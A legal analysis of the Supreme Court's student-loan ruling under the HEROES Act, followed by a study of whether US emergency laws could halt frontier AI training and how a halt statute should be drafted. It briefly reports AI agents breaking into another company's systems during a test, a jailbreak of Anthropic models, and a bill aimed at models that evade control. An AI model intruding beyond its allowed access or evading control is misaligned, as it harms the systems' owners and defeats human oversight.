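Opinion on the plan did not divide neatly along party lines. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked the Court to treat the loan case and a dispute over migrants at the southern border as cases about emergency powers, and proposed a standard for judging both. Its staff explained the proposal in Lawfare, and Shugerman thought it similar to his own. In the Federalist Society panel discussion *What Are the Limits of Emergency Executive Powers*, one speaker listed the plan among recent misuses of such powers, along with Title 42, the public-health provision that Trump used to turn migrants away during the pandemic and Biden continued to use.

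The usual comparison was with Trump's border wall, for which he declared an emergency in 2019 and relied on a law that lets the Secretary of Defense pay for construction needed to support troops. An essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy argued that the two measures had much in common, and that a win for Biden would set a dangerous precedent for presidents who want to spend money without Congress. The Nation's *Student Debtors Need the Supreme Court to Not Be Wildly Unprincipled* answered that Trump had manufactured his crisis, whereas the pandemic had caused a real economic emergency.

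*The Nation* is right that the pandemic was a real emergency, but this does not settle whether the plan was a response to it. The necessity limit would be easy to meet if any real emergency could justify any popular measure. The comparison with the wall is unfair to Biden in one respect, because he had a plausible argument that many borrowers would suffer, though his department did too little to identify them.

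### A dirty bomb in Chicago

Kagan chose her Chicago hypothetical to resemble the attacks that had led Congress to write these laws. In it, people who fled a radioactive "dirty bomb" need new homes and probably new jobs, while their loan bills keep arriving. The Secretary offers them a $10,000 discharge to prevent mass defaults.

Kagan then went through the Act's conditions. The President has declared a national emergency, the relief goes only to affected individuals, and the Secretary has deemed it necessary to keep them from being left in a worse position to repay. The Secretary can therefore set aside the old conditions for discharge and substitute ones the victims meet. She wrote that if he did not use these powers, "Congress would be appalled."

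Under the majority's reading, the victims would have only the ordinary law, which discharges the loans of people the bomb killed or permanently disabled. Those who lost only their homes and jobs would still owe all their principal, though the Secretary could excuse them from paperwork and suspend collection if they defaulted.

Kagan's example is a strong objection to the majority's reading. She also wrote that if the Chicago plan is legal, "so too is this real one". That is true as far as the verbs are concerned, since both plans add a new ground for discharge, but the plans differ under the necessity limit. In Chicago the link between the emergency and a borrower's trouble is obvious, because the Secretary is helping people who had to flee. In 2022 he was helping almost everyone with a loan, two and a half years after the emergency began and after a long pause in payments.

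The necessity limit would also restrain the Secretary in Chicago. If most people had found similar work within a year, a temporary pause might be enough, and he would struggle to justify discharging $10,000 per borrower. If the city stayed empty and its residents had lost their homes and businesses, a discharge would be much easier to defend.

### Two footnotes about the pause

Kagan's other test case was the payment pause, which she thought the majority's reasoning would also make unlawful. If so, she wrote, the Secretary could do "no more than fiddle" in a national emergency. Roberts replied in footnote 5 that the Court was deciding only the case before it, and that a challenge to the pause "may involve different considerations with respect to both standing and the merits".

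He did not name the considerations, but some are easy to guess. A pause does not close accounts, so a servicer would not lose its fees as MOHELA would have under the plan. On the merits, the pause is easier to defend as a waiver. Congress had also ordered the pause itself in 2020, and in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 it ended the pause 60 days after 30 June that year. Neither law shows that Congress thought the Secretary could have acted alone, but a court might hesitate to strike down a measure that Congress had first adopted and then wound down.

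Roberts's two footnotes do not fit together well. In footnote 6 he used the pause as a reason to doubt that cancellation was necessary, but in footnote 5 he declined to say whether the pause was lawful. If it was unlawful, the Court could hardly expect the Secretary to have chosen it over cancellation. Kagan made this point, and the majority did not answer it.

### How the department has used the Act since

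The Department of Education published a notice winding up its COVID-19 waivers on 16 June 2023, two weeks before the ruling. The Department stated that each waiver served the Act's purposes independently, so a court could strike one down and leave the others. It treated every student enrolled in higher education as an affected individual and every borrower in repayment as an affected borrower, regardless of whether the pandemic had hurt them.

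The most ambitious item in it is Fresh Start, which the department had announced in April 2022. It let about 7.5 million borrowers in default return to ordinary repayment with no overdue balance. The department explained that many people had lost their jobs and fallen behind during the emergency. But the programme mainly covered defaults from before 13 March 2020, which the pandemic cannot have caused. At most, the pandemic made it harder to get out of default, which normally takes nine monthly payments within ten months.

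After the ruling, the Department of Education returned to the older kind of relief. Its January 2024 notice, which renewed most of the old package until January 2029, mainly concerns people called up for military service. For example, if service prevents a borrower from submitting her yearly proof of income, her monthly payment can stay the same for up to three years. When schools and loan agencies suspend collection of a defaulted loan, they can rely on the borrower's hazardous-duty pay as evidence that she is serving.

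Most of these waivers depend on a link between the emergency and the borrower's difficulty, which the cancellation plan lacked. The notice is also a little narrower than the 2017 package it replaced. Colleges can no longer use the Act to adjust the calculation of students' financial need for whole groups and must do it case by case. The Department of Education still listed the waivers on its *Higher Education Policy* page in April 2026, under the second Trump administration.

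An activated reservist still gets real help from the statute, so Kagan exaggerated when she warned that the ruling "neutered the statute for all future uses". But it is the kind of help that Secretaries were giving before 2020.

### What each ground would leave a future Secretary

The table applies the majority's reading and the necessity limit separately to the measures above. The Court has ruled only on the 2022 plan, and only on the verbs, so the other entries are predictions.

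| Measure | Majority's reading of "waive or modify" | Necessity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 cancellation plan | Fails | Probably fails, but a plan for borrowers who had lost income might pass |
| $10,000 discharge for people who fled Chicago | Almost certainly fails | Passes if their losses are lasting |
| Payment pause in March 2020 | May pass as a waiver | Passes |
| Payment pause in late 2022 | May pass as a waiver | Doubtful for borrowers whom the pandemic had not hurt |
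| Fresh Start, for defaults before the pandemic | May pass, because it mostly lifts the penalties for default | Doubtful |
| 2024 waivers for servicemembers | Pass | Pass |

The verbs limit the kind of relief a Secretary can give, whatever the emergency, while the necessity limit allows any kind as long as he shows who needs it and why. A government facing a real disaster would be much better off losing under the necessity limit. If the department had lost over evidence, it could have gathered tax records, narrowed the plan to people whose earnings had fallen, and tried again. Because it lost over the meaning of "modify", it had to find another statute, and it turned to the Higher Education Act.

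The majority had a reason to prefer the broader ruling, however. If the Court had relied on necessity alone, a future Education Secretary might have been able to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars of debt in the next recession, provided the President had declared an emergency and the department's economists had produced the supporting analysis. Judges would then have had to assess forecasts of default rates, which they are not well placed to do. Under Roberts's reading, they interpret the statute's words instead, and can reach the same answer every time.

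That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the major questions doctrine would still have stood in the way of a plan as large as the 2022 one. The Court could have rejected this plan on the evidence, said nothing about "modify", and left a Secretary free to discharge the debts of borrowers in a bombed city. Congress can still restore that power by adding a sentence to the Act that lets the Secretary reduce loan balances in an emergency. Any plan under that sentence would have to meet the necessity limit, and the courts would have to decide the question that Roberts left open in footnote 6.

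## Could existing US emergency laws be used to halt frontier AI?

No one in the United States has ordered a frontier AI halt (a binding government order to stop training or developing the most capable AI models). No federal law in force mentions one, so an official who wanted to issue it would have to find the power in a statute that Congress wrote for something else. The Secretary of Education had the same problem when he tried to cancel student debt in 2022, as did President Trump when he based tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Supreme Court ruled against both.

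### What companies and officials had done by late 2026

The pauses in AI training during 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it could safely restart.

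On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not require anyone to pause. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its main terms, including internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits. The signers say they "believe" each company "should" adopt them. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies' only firm commitment is that they "will" meet regularly to set standards.

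The government came closest to halting frontier AI on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Lawfare. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way round the models' safety restrictions (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

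Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law that doesn't depend on an emergency. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers this use. When a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether this counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review also called it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, when his order covered foreigners from everywhere. The order applied only to two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train others.

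Officials have since claimed they could do something similar again. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and said the executive branch had many other tools, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump set up that month. Its tasks include recommending how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that another vice chair, Scott Kupor, argued against slowing down at all, saying in an interview that there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop foreign rivals.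 No official appears to have said publicly that existing law lets the government stop a company from training a model.

### Five questions for any candidate law

The rulings on student debt, evictions, power plants and tariffs suggest what a court would ask about such an order:

- **What does the verb mean?** "Modify" did not cover adding a new ground for discharging loans.
- **What does the verb act on?** The Secretary could waive provisions of law, and a loan balance is not a provision.
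- **How have officials used the power before?** Judges distrust a large power that nobody had noticed for decades.
- **Does the official work in that field?** The Court doubted that a health agency should be regulating landlords.
- **How large is the effect?** The bigger it is, the clearer the authority the Court expects from Congress.

The first four questions have different answers under each law below. The fifth depends mostly on the halt itself.

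### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defence. Title I lets him require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, a power the government uses regularly. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this second power as largely untested.

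The government would have little trouble showing that this power covers the inputs to frontier AI. The Act defines "facilities" to include buildings, which covers a data centre, and "materials" to include products and components, which covers the chips inside. Its definition of "services" extends to work needed to develop a critical technology. A President could therefore point to something the statute names, which Cardona could not do when he reduced loan balances.

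The verb "allocate" is harder. It usually means to share something out or assign it to a use. The government would argue that an official who allocates computing power may give none to frontier training. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act provide some support, because they allow orders that tell a company to stop producing an item or that prohibit the use of particular facilities. There is also a wartime precedent. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, under an allocation power whose wording Congress largely repeated in the 1950 Act. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation.

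But the board closed the gold mines because it wanted their miners and equipment for copper and other metals the war effort needed. A frontier AI halt would leave the chips idle or running older models, and its purpose would be to prevent new frontier models from being built. A judge who read the statute's verbs as narrowly as Roberts read "modify" would probably call this a ban and say that Congress would have written "prohibit" if it had meant to authorize one.

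The Act's main limit adds to this difficulty. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the defence effort cannot otherwise get enough without causing serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this as a condition on Title I generally. An order limited to data centres might fall outside it, since a data centre is a facility rather than a material. Either way, Congress had shortages in mind, whereas a President ordering a halt would be claiming that the country had too much of something.

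During the Korean War, officials used the Defense Production Act to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers, and in the pandemic they used it to redirect medical supplies. In October 2026, Trump turned to the Act to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports. These measures, too, were meant to increase production or to send goods where the government needed them most.

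#### The Act and AI companies

Two administrations have turned to the Defense Production Act in dealing with AI, but neither used it to halt AI development. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which relied on Title VII of the act, the part that lets the government gather information about industry. The order required companies to report large training runs, safety test results, and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Some Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

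A year later Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act far more aggressively. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face an order under the Act. According to Lawfare, by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and instead labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its products across the government.

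Hegseth wanted to compel a company to supply AI, which is much closer to the Act's purpose than making it stop. Rozenshtein still thought the legal question was difficult. He thought the breadth of the allocation power gave the government the better argument if it only wanted an existing product on new terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because the Act does not clearly allow the government to demand a product the company does not make. He also pointed out that the government could hardly call Anthropic's technology both a security risk and essential to national defence. A President who ordered a halt under the Act would face a similar problem, because he would have to explain how shutting down data centres promotes the national defence.

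The Defense Production Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so if a new model could disable power grids or hospitals, stopping its training would plausibly protect them. The government would also have a fairly strong case on expertise. The Commerce Department administers most of the Act's industrial orders, controls exports of advanced chips and has tested AI models for security risks. It knows far more about AI than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention knew about rental housing when it halted evictions during the pandemic.

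Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Most of it was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. A bill to renew the Act for longer, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would add a step to a halt but do little to prevent one, because presidents can easily declare national emergencies.

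The Defense Production Act might be more useful to companies that wanted to stop together. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, but Section 708 of the Act gives them a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the President has initiated and the Attorney General has approved as necessary for national defence. Trump has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. An agreed pause on frontier training would need a similar finding and companies willing to sign, but it would not require a strained reading of the word "allocate".

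### IEEPA

The verbs in IEEPA suit a halt much better. Once the President has declared an emergency under the Act, he may "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" a long list of dealings in property. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that these verbs do not authorize tariffs, but nobody doubts that they let him forbid such dealings.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act limits what a President may forbid. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and the banned transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The danger from a model that an American company trains in Texas would be mainly domestic. A President could try to meet the foreign-threat requirement by declaring that Chinese spies might steal the model. That would be a real foreign threat, but it would justify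 better security or limits on access to the model more readily than a ban on building it.

The President could also try to use foreign investment as a basis for acting under IEEPA, which refers to "any interest". Foreign funds own shares in several leading AI companies, and a lawyer could argue that a Gulf investor's small stake gives a foreign national an interest in everything the company owns. That reading is too broad, because foreigners hold shares in nearly every large American company, so the President could use a law about foreign property to shut down most of the economy. The Treasury applies its sanctions more narrowly, generally treating a company as off limits because of its owners only if sanctioned people hold at least half of it.

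IEEPA also bars the President from regulating, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. This exemption would be a serious obstacle to an IEEPA order that stopped foreigners from chatting with an American model, since most of what they receive is text. It is less clear whether model weights count, because few people would call those files information in the ordinary sense. An order against training would raise the exemption only indirectly, because a company that trains a model in its own data centre isn't exporting anything.

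Presidents have already used IEEPA in ways that affect AI, each time targeting foreigners. Biden's 2023 order invoked it to have American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. Another of his orders that year led to limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Commerce and Treasury, the departments involved, were acting well within their fields.

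A President could therefore use IEEPA to cut off foreign customers, foreign-owned data centres or foreign-funded projects. A company that depended on them might have to slow down considerably. The June episode showed how far a restriction on foreigners can spread when a company can't separate them from everyone else. But the government would find it hard to use a law about foreign property to stop an American company from training models with American money and data centres.

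### Section 706 of the Communications Act

People who worry about an "internet kill switch" usually have section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 in mind. It lets the President "cause the closing" of communication facilities in a crisis, which is clear language for the government to rely on. The conditions differ for radio and wire: the President may close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but to close a facility for "wire communication", which covers cables and so most of the internet, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

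The second part is the relevant one, because data centres use cables. A President who said that a rival power's AI programme amounted to a threat of war might meet the first requirement, since judges would hesitate to contradict him. He would then have to show that a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The statutory definition is broad, covering the equipment and services incidental to sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds" by cable. A data centre that answers users' questions arguably fits. One that is training a model mostly does arithmetic, and its chips exchange signals over cables only to complete the calculation. If that were enough, an accountant's office with a computer network would also be a communication facility.

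Section 706 was used mostly during the Second World War, when the government took control of radio stations and silenced amateur operators. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. In 2010 some senators argued for a narrower law on the grounds that section 706 might already allow a president to shut down parts of the internet. No president has tried to do so. The Federal Communications Commission, which writes the rules the section lets a president suspend, has no particular expertise in judging whether an AI model is safe to train.

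Using Section 706 would also be crude, because closing a data centre closes it for everyone, including hospitals and banks with data stored there. The section is probably the least promising of the three laws for ordering a halt in peacetime. During a war, it might be useful for disconnecting an AI system that was already attacking other computers.

State governors also have emergency powers. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include man-made events, and let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer private property. But a governor could act only within one state, and companies can move training to another.

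### How large is a halt?

The Supreme Court has measured size in money, so a court would want to know how much money is at stake. The table's 2026 entry comes from figures that the Financial Times compiled after companies published their first-quarter results, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The tariff figure is a government projection that Roberts repeated in *Learning Resources*.

| Measure | Amount | What the amount represents |
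|---|---|---|
| Eviction moratorium (2021) | Nearly $50 billion | Rental assistance that Congress approved, which the Court used as a rough guide |
| Cancellation plan (2022) | $430 billion | Loan principal the plan would have cancelled |
| Emergency tariffs (2025) | $4 trillion | Projected reduction in the federal deficit |
| AI investment (2026, as planned after first-quarter results) | About $725 billion | One year's capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta |

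These figures measure different things, and the last is not the cost of a halt. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing, and data centres could still run existing models while training stopped. A two-week pause in training might cost little, but an indefinite halt could destroy much of the value of investments companies made expecting better models. Amazon and Alphabet have also raised their spending plans since that count.

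Even so, a long halt would almost certainly count as a major question. The planned spending is more than fourteen times the amount that was enough to raise one in the eviction case, and the issue is clearly politically significant because lawmakers are arguing about whether to restrain AI. The government also could not repeat its student-loan argument that the doctrine does not apply to benefits, because a halt is a prohibition.

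### Who could sue?

The government's best defence of the cancellation plan was that its challengers lacked standing, but that argument would not help it defend a halt on frontier AI. A company ordered to stop training would lose contracts, staff time and the use of expensive equipment, and a court order lifting the halt would end those losses. Cloud providers and chip makers that lost sales might also have standing.

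An AI company with standing to sue might prefer to negotiate with officials who can also refuse it export licences or government contracts. Anthropic shut its models down in June, and the first legal challenge came eleven days later from one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which argued that the order went beyond any law the government could rely on. MOHELA, too, had stayed out of court. However, a halt would affect several companies, and only one of them would need to sue.

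After *Trump v. CASA*, a judge who thought the halt unlawful could probably protect only the companies that had sued. One company could then resume training while its rivals waited, giving each rival a strong reason to sue. A court could avoid this by vacating the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, but probably not if the President had issued it himself, and Congress has excluded most export-control decisions from the Act. Companies challenging an export order would have to argue that it violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond the statute.

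### Two forecasts

The argument that courts would strike down a halt starts with the text of the three laws, which deal with shortages, foreign property and communications. The government would have to read one of them as a power to decide which technologies Americans may develop, and no earlier official has done so. The Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, even though he said a strike would endanger the troops. In *Learning Resources* it did not let a declared emergency make up for words missing from the statute. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to create a shutdown power, including one that would give it to the Department of Homeland Security (reported in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Challengers would ask why anyone needed those bills if the President already had the power, much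 as Roberts used the 80 bills on student loans.

Challengers could also argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* contends that the amendment protects much of the activity of developing and using AI. Courts have not settled whether training a model is speech, but they often choose the narrower reading of a statute to avoid deciding such a question. That would hurt the government's case even if the First Amendment argument was doubtful.

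The opposite forecast is that the courts would uphold a halt, because a President would probably order it after something frightening had happened, with classified evidence that judges could not easily check. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries, accepting his national-security reasons largely at face value. The Defense Production Act repeatedly leaves matters to what the President "deems necessary or appropriate", and Congress passed it so that he could direct private industry. Barrett's way of reading statutes in context might also help the President, because Congress wrote the Act for national defence and gave its powers to him personally.

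The votes are also less predictable than the student-loan ruling suggests. The three dissenters in the tariff case thought that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, and they might extend that to national security. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reject the doctrine altogether. If those six justices read "to such extent as he shall deem necessary" broadly, the government would win without Roberts, Gorsuch or Barrett. But the three liberal justices voted against the tariffs on an ordinary reading of IEEPA, and the ordinary meaning of "allocate" does not include forbidding.

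The length and breadth of the order would probably matter more than which law it cited. An industry-wide halt lasting many months would give companies time to sue and courts time to read the statute closely, and it would most likely fail. An order against one model after a documented incident has a much better chance, partly because it could end before a court ruled. The government lifted its June restrictions a week after the first lawsuit. James Baker, a former military appeals judge quoted by Rozenshtein, has said of the Defense Production Act that sometimes the mere "availability of potential authority" gives officials enough leverage to get what they want. A President might therefore get a short pause by threatening to use a power, even if the courts would have ruled against him.

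## How would a law have to be worded to authorise an AI halt?

Congress could avoid most of the argument over words like "allocate" by passing a standby law authorising officials to order a frontier AI halt when stated conditions are met. No such law existed in late 2026, though one House bill came close. The law would have to meet the standard the Supreme Court set in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where Roberts wrote that a decision of great consequence must rest with "Congress itself, or an agency acting pursuant to a clear delegation".

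### Choosing the words

The tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), is the safest guide to choosing a law's verbs, because six justices, including Kagan, agreed on that part of the opinion. IEEPA gives the President nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and none of them plainly covers a tax on imports. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress would have granted that power expressly, as it had in its tariff laws. The government had argued that a tariff falls between compelling imports and prohibiting them, so a law that allows both extremes must allow what lies between. Roberts replied that tariffs differ in kind because they raise revenue. Kagan had made an argument similar to the government's about "waive or modify" in 2023, but here she joined Roberts. Drafters should therefore not expect a court to infer an unlisted power because it falls between two listed ones.

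Limits would also strengthen the law, because a court will more readily believe that Congress granted a very large power if Congress also confined it. A federal appeals court had complained, before the case reached the justices, that the tariffs were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", and the justices observed that Congress normally grants tariff powers "clearly and with careful constraints".

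| Drafting choice | Risky wording | Safer wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "regulate", "modify", "address" | "suspend", "prohibit" | Courts are reluctant to find a drastic power in a mild verb |
| Object | "artificial intelligence" | Training runs above a stated number of computing operations | Cardona could waive provisions, but a loan balance is not a provision |
| Trigger | Any declared national emergency | A written finding that training poses a stated danger | Little connected the cancellation plan to the people the pandemic had hurt |
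| Decision-maker | Any agency the President chooses | The Secretary of Commerce | Courts distrust agencies working outside their field |
| Duration | None given | 60 days, with renewal on a new finding | A short order is easier to see as a response to an emergency |
| Cost | No mention | A statement that an order may cost companies billions of dollars | Roberts could not believe that the Congress of 2003 had $430 billion in mind |

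"Suspend" is probably a better verb than "prohibit" for a temporary power, since it implies that training will resume. One disadvantage for the government of naming the Secretary rather than the President is that a court could then vacate an unlawful order.

### Three drafts

Suppose three members of Congress each write a short halt law:

- **General draft:** "In a national emergency involving artificial intelligence, the Secretary of Commerce may take such measures as are necessary to protect the public."
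- **Waiver draft:** "In a national emergency, the Secretary of Commerce may waive or modify any rule that applies to the development of artificial intelligence."
- **Suspension draft:** "If the Secretary of Commerce finds in writing that training frontier models poses an imminent risk of mass casualties, the Secretary may suspend for up to 60 days all training runs that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Congress recognises that a suspension may cost developers many billions of dollars."

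After an alarming incident, the Secretary cites one of these laws and orders every American company to stop frontier training for 60 days.

The waiver draft is the first to fail, because a halt imposes a burden and a waiver only removes one. If the rules already required companies to report large training runs, the Secretary could excuse them from reporting or move the deadline, but turning a duty to report into a ban on training would be, in the phrase Roberts took from *MCI*, "the introduction of a whole new regime". Kagan's broader reading would probably not save the order, because the replacement conditions in her examples were all part of a scheme of relief. Barrett's approach doesn't help either, since a reasonable reader would not look for a shutdown power in a clause about relaxing rules.

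The general draft is a harder case. A suspension is a "measure", and nothing in the sentence excludes it, so the draft would probably survive a challenge decided on the wording alone. The nearest comparison is the public-health law behind the eviction moratorium, which lists inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and similar steps and then adds "other measures". The Court took the list as a guide to what the other measures could be. The general draft has no list to narrow it, but the majority would still apply the major questions doctrine, as it did in *West Virginia*.

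Barrett would ask how a reasonable reader would understand the general draft. The draft names artificial intelligence and applies only in an emergency, which favours the Secretary, but nothing in it suggests that Congress considered closing down the most expensive research in the country. She might well accept a two-week order against one company whose model had attacked a hospital, but reject a 60-day halt for the whole industry. The draft fails a strict clear-statement rule because Congress never mentioned stopping anything.

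The suspension draft survives all three methods because its verb names the act, its object is defined, and Congress has acknowledged the cost. But a strict judge would hold the Secretary to its exact terms, and would strike down an order against a smaller training run or against the use of a finished model.

| Draft | Majority's reading of the words | Barrett's context approach | Strict clear-statement rule |
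|---|---|---|---|
| General | Probably survives, but the majority would then apply the major questions doctrine | Uncertain, and better for a short order against one company | Fails |
| Waiver | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Suspension | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Companies could still challenge the suspension draft on other grounds. They could argue that Congress had delegated too much power, a claim the Court rejected for a telephone-subsidy fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), or that the government owed them compensation.

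### Vague words that work

Existing laws that let officials stop an activity at once are a good test of Barrett's claim that context can make general wording clear.

On 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The ban lasted 20 months, and Boeing estimated in January 2020 that it would cost more than $18 billion. The FAA relied on a law that lets it "issue orders immediately to meet the emergency" when it finds an emergency affecting air safety. That wording is nearly as loose as the general draft, with no mention of grounding, aircraft or a time limit, yet hardly anyone thought the FAA had exceeded its powers.

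The reason is the rest of aviation law, which bars anyone from flying a civil aircraft in the United States without an FAA certificate that it is airworthy, and expressly lets the agency suspend such certificates. Temporarily grounding a model of aircraft is an ordinary extension of deciding whether it may fly at all. This supports Barrett, because the general clause took its meaning from the law around it. If Congress first required a federal licence for frontier training, a loosely worded emergency clause in the same law would be much safer than the general draft on its own.

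The tariff ruling contains a similar example of a clue in the enacted text. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court let the President charge fees on imported oil under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, although the operative subsection did not mention fees. The Court explained in 2026 that the subsection had sweeping language of a kind IEEPA lacks, and that the subsection next to it referred to duties.

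Barrett is right that context can help show what Congress authorised, but the HEROES Act's favourable history did not persuade her, so a drafter can rely on context only by writing it into the law. Her babysitter examples suggest what to write. Congress could fund inspectors to monitor training runs, much as a parent might leave amusement park tickets on the counter, and it could estimate what a halt would cost, as a parent might mention a $2,000 budget.

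Past practice, one of Justice Barrett's clues to a statute's meaning, will always count against a standby law. Officials may leave a halt power unused for years, and its first use will then look novel. Chief Justice Roberts gave this kind of reason for rejecting the IEEPA tariffs, noting that no president had used the statute to impose tariffs in half a century. Novelty matters less if the verb granting the power is plain.

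Financial law is a better model for duration. The Securities and Exchange Commission may "summarily" suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. It may also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, if the President doesn't disapprove. That second power could freeze a large part of the economy, and Congress granted it in a sentence that states what the Commission may suspend, for how long, and the President's power to block it. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not keep one company's shares suspended for over a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders on the same facts. The suspension draft doesn't mention renewal, so a court would probably allow only one 60-day order for each danger.

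Some other laws address a single kind of danger. A federal mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" orders everyone out of the affected area until the danger has gone. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must then offer the maker a quick hearing. The government already inspects the mines and approves the drugs to which these powers apply.

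### The bill that comes closest

The nearest thing to a standby halt law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders "suspending or restricting" a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, but only after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

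The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days, and the company can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Expressly authorising renewal avoids the problem in *Sloan*, but it also means a halt could continue for years in 90-day periods. A more cautious law might require Congress to approve the third or fourth period.

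The FRONTIER Act would do well under all three methods if the Secretary used it to stop one dangerous training run, but an industry-wide halt would be harder to defend. Each order must identify the developer and the models it covers, and the finding must be about "that model". A Secretary who thought frontier training had become too dangerous in general would need a separate finding about each company. Companies that had suffered no incident would have a strong argument that the law did not reach them.

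The definitions also leave a gap. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company could argue that the Secretary has no power over a run that has not yet passed that number. The government has a good reply, because the bill also covers companies that have "initiated the training of" such a model, and a power over "development" would mean little if it began only when training had finished. Congress could still remove the doubt with a few words. The suspension draft, for example, would do so if it read "use or are designed to use". The introduced text also has smaller errors, such as several references to "subsection (l)" for a definition that is numbered 12.

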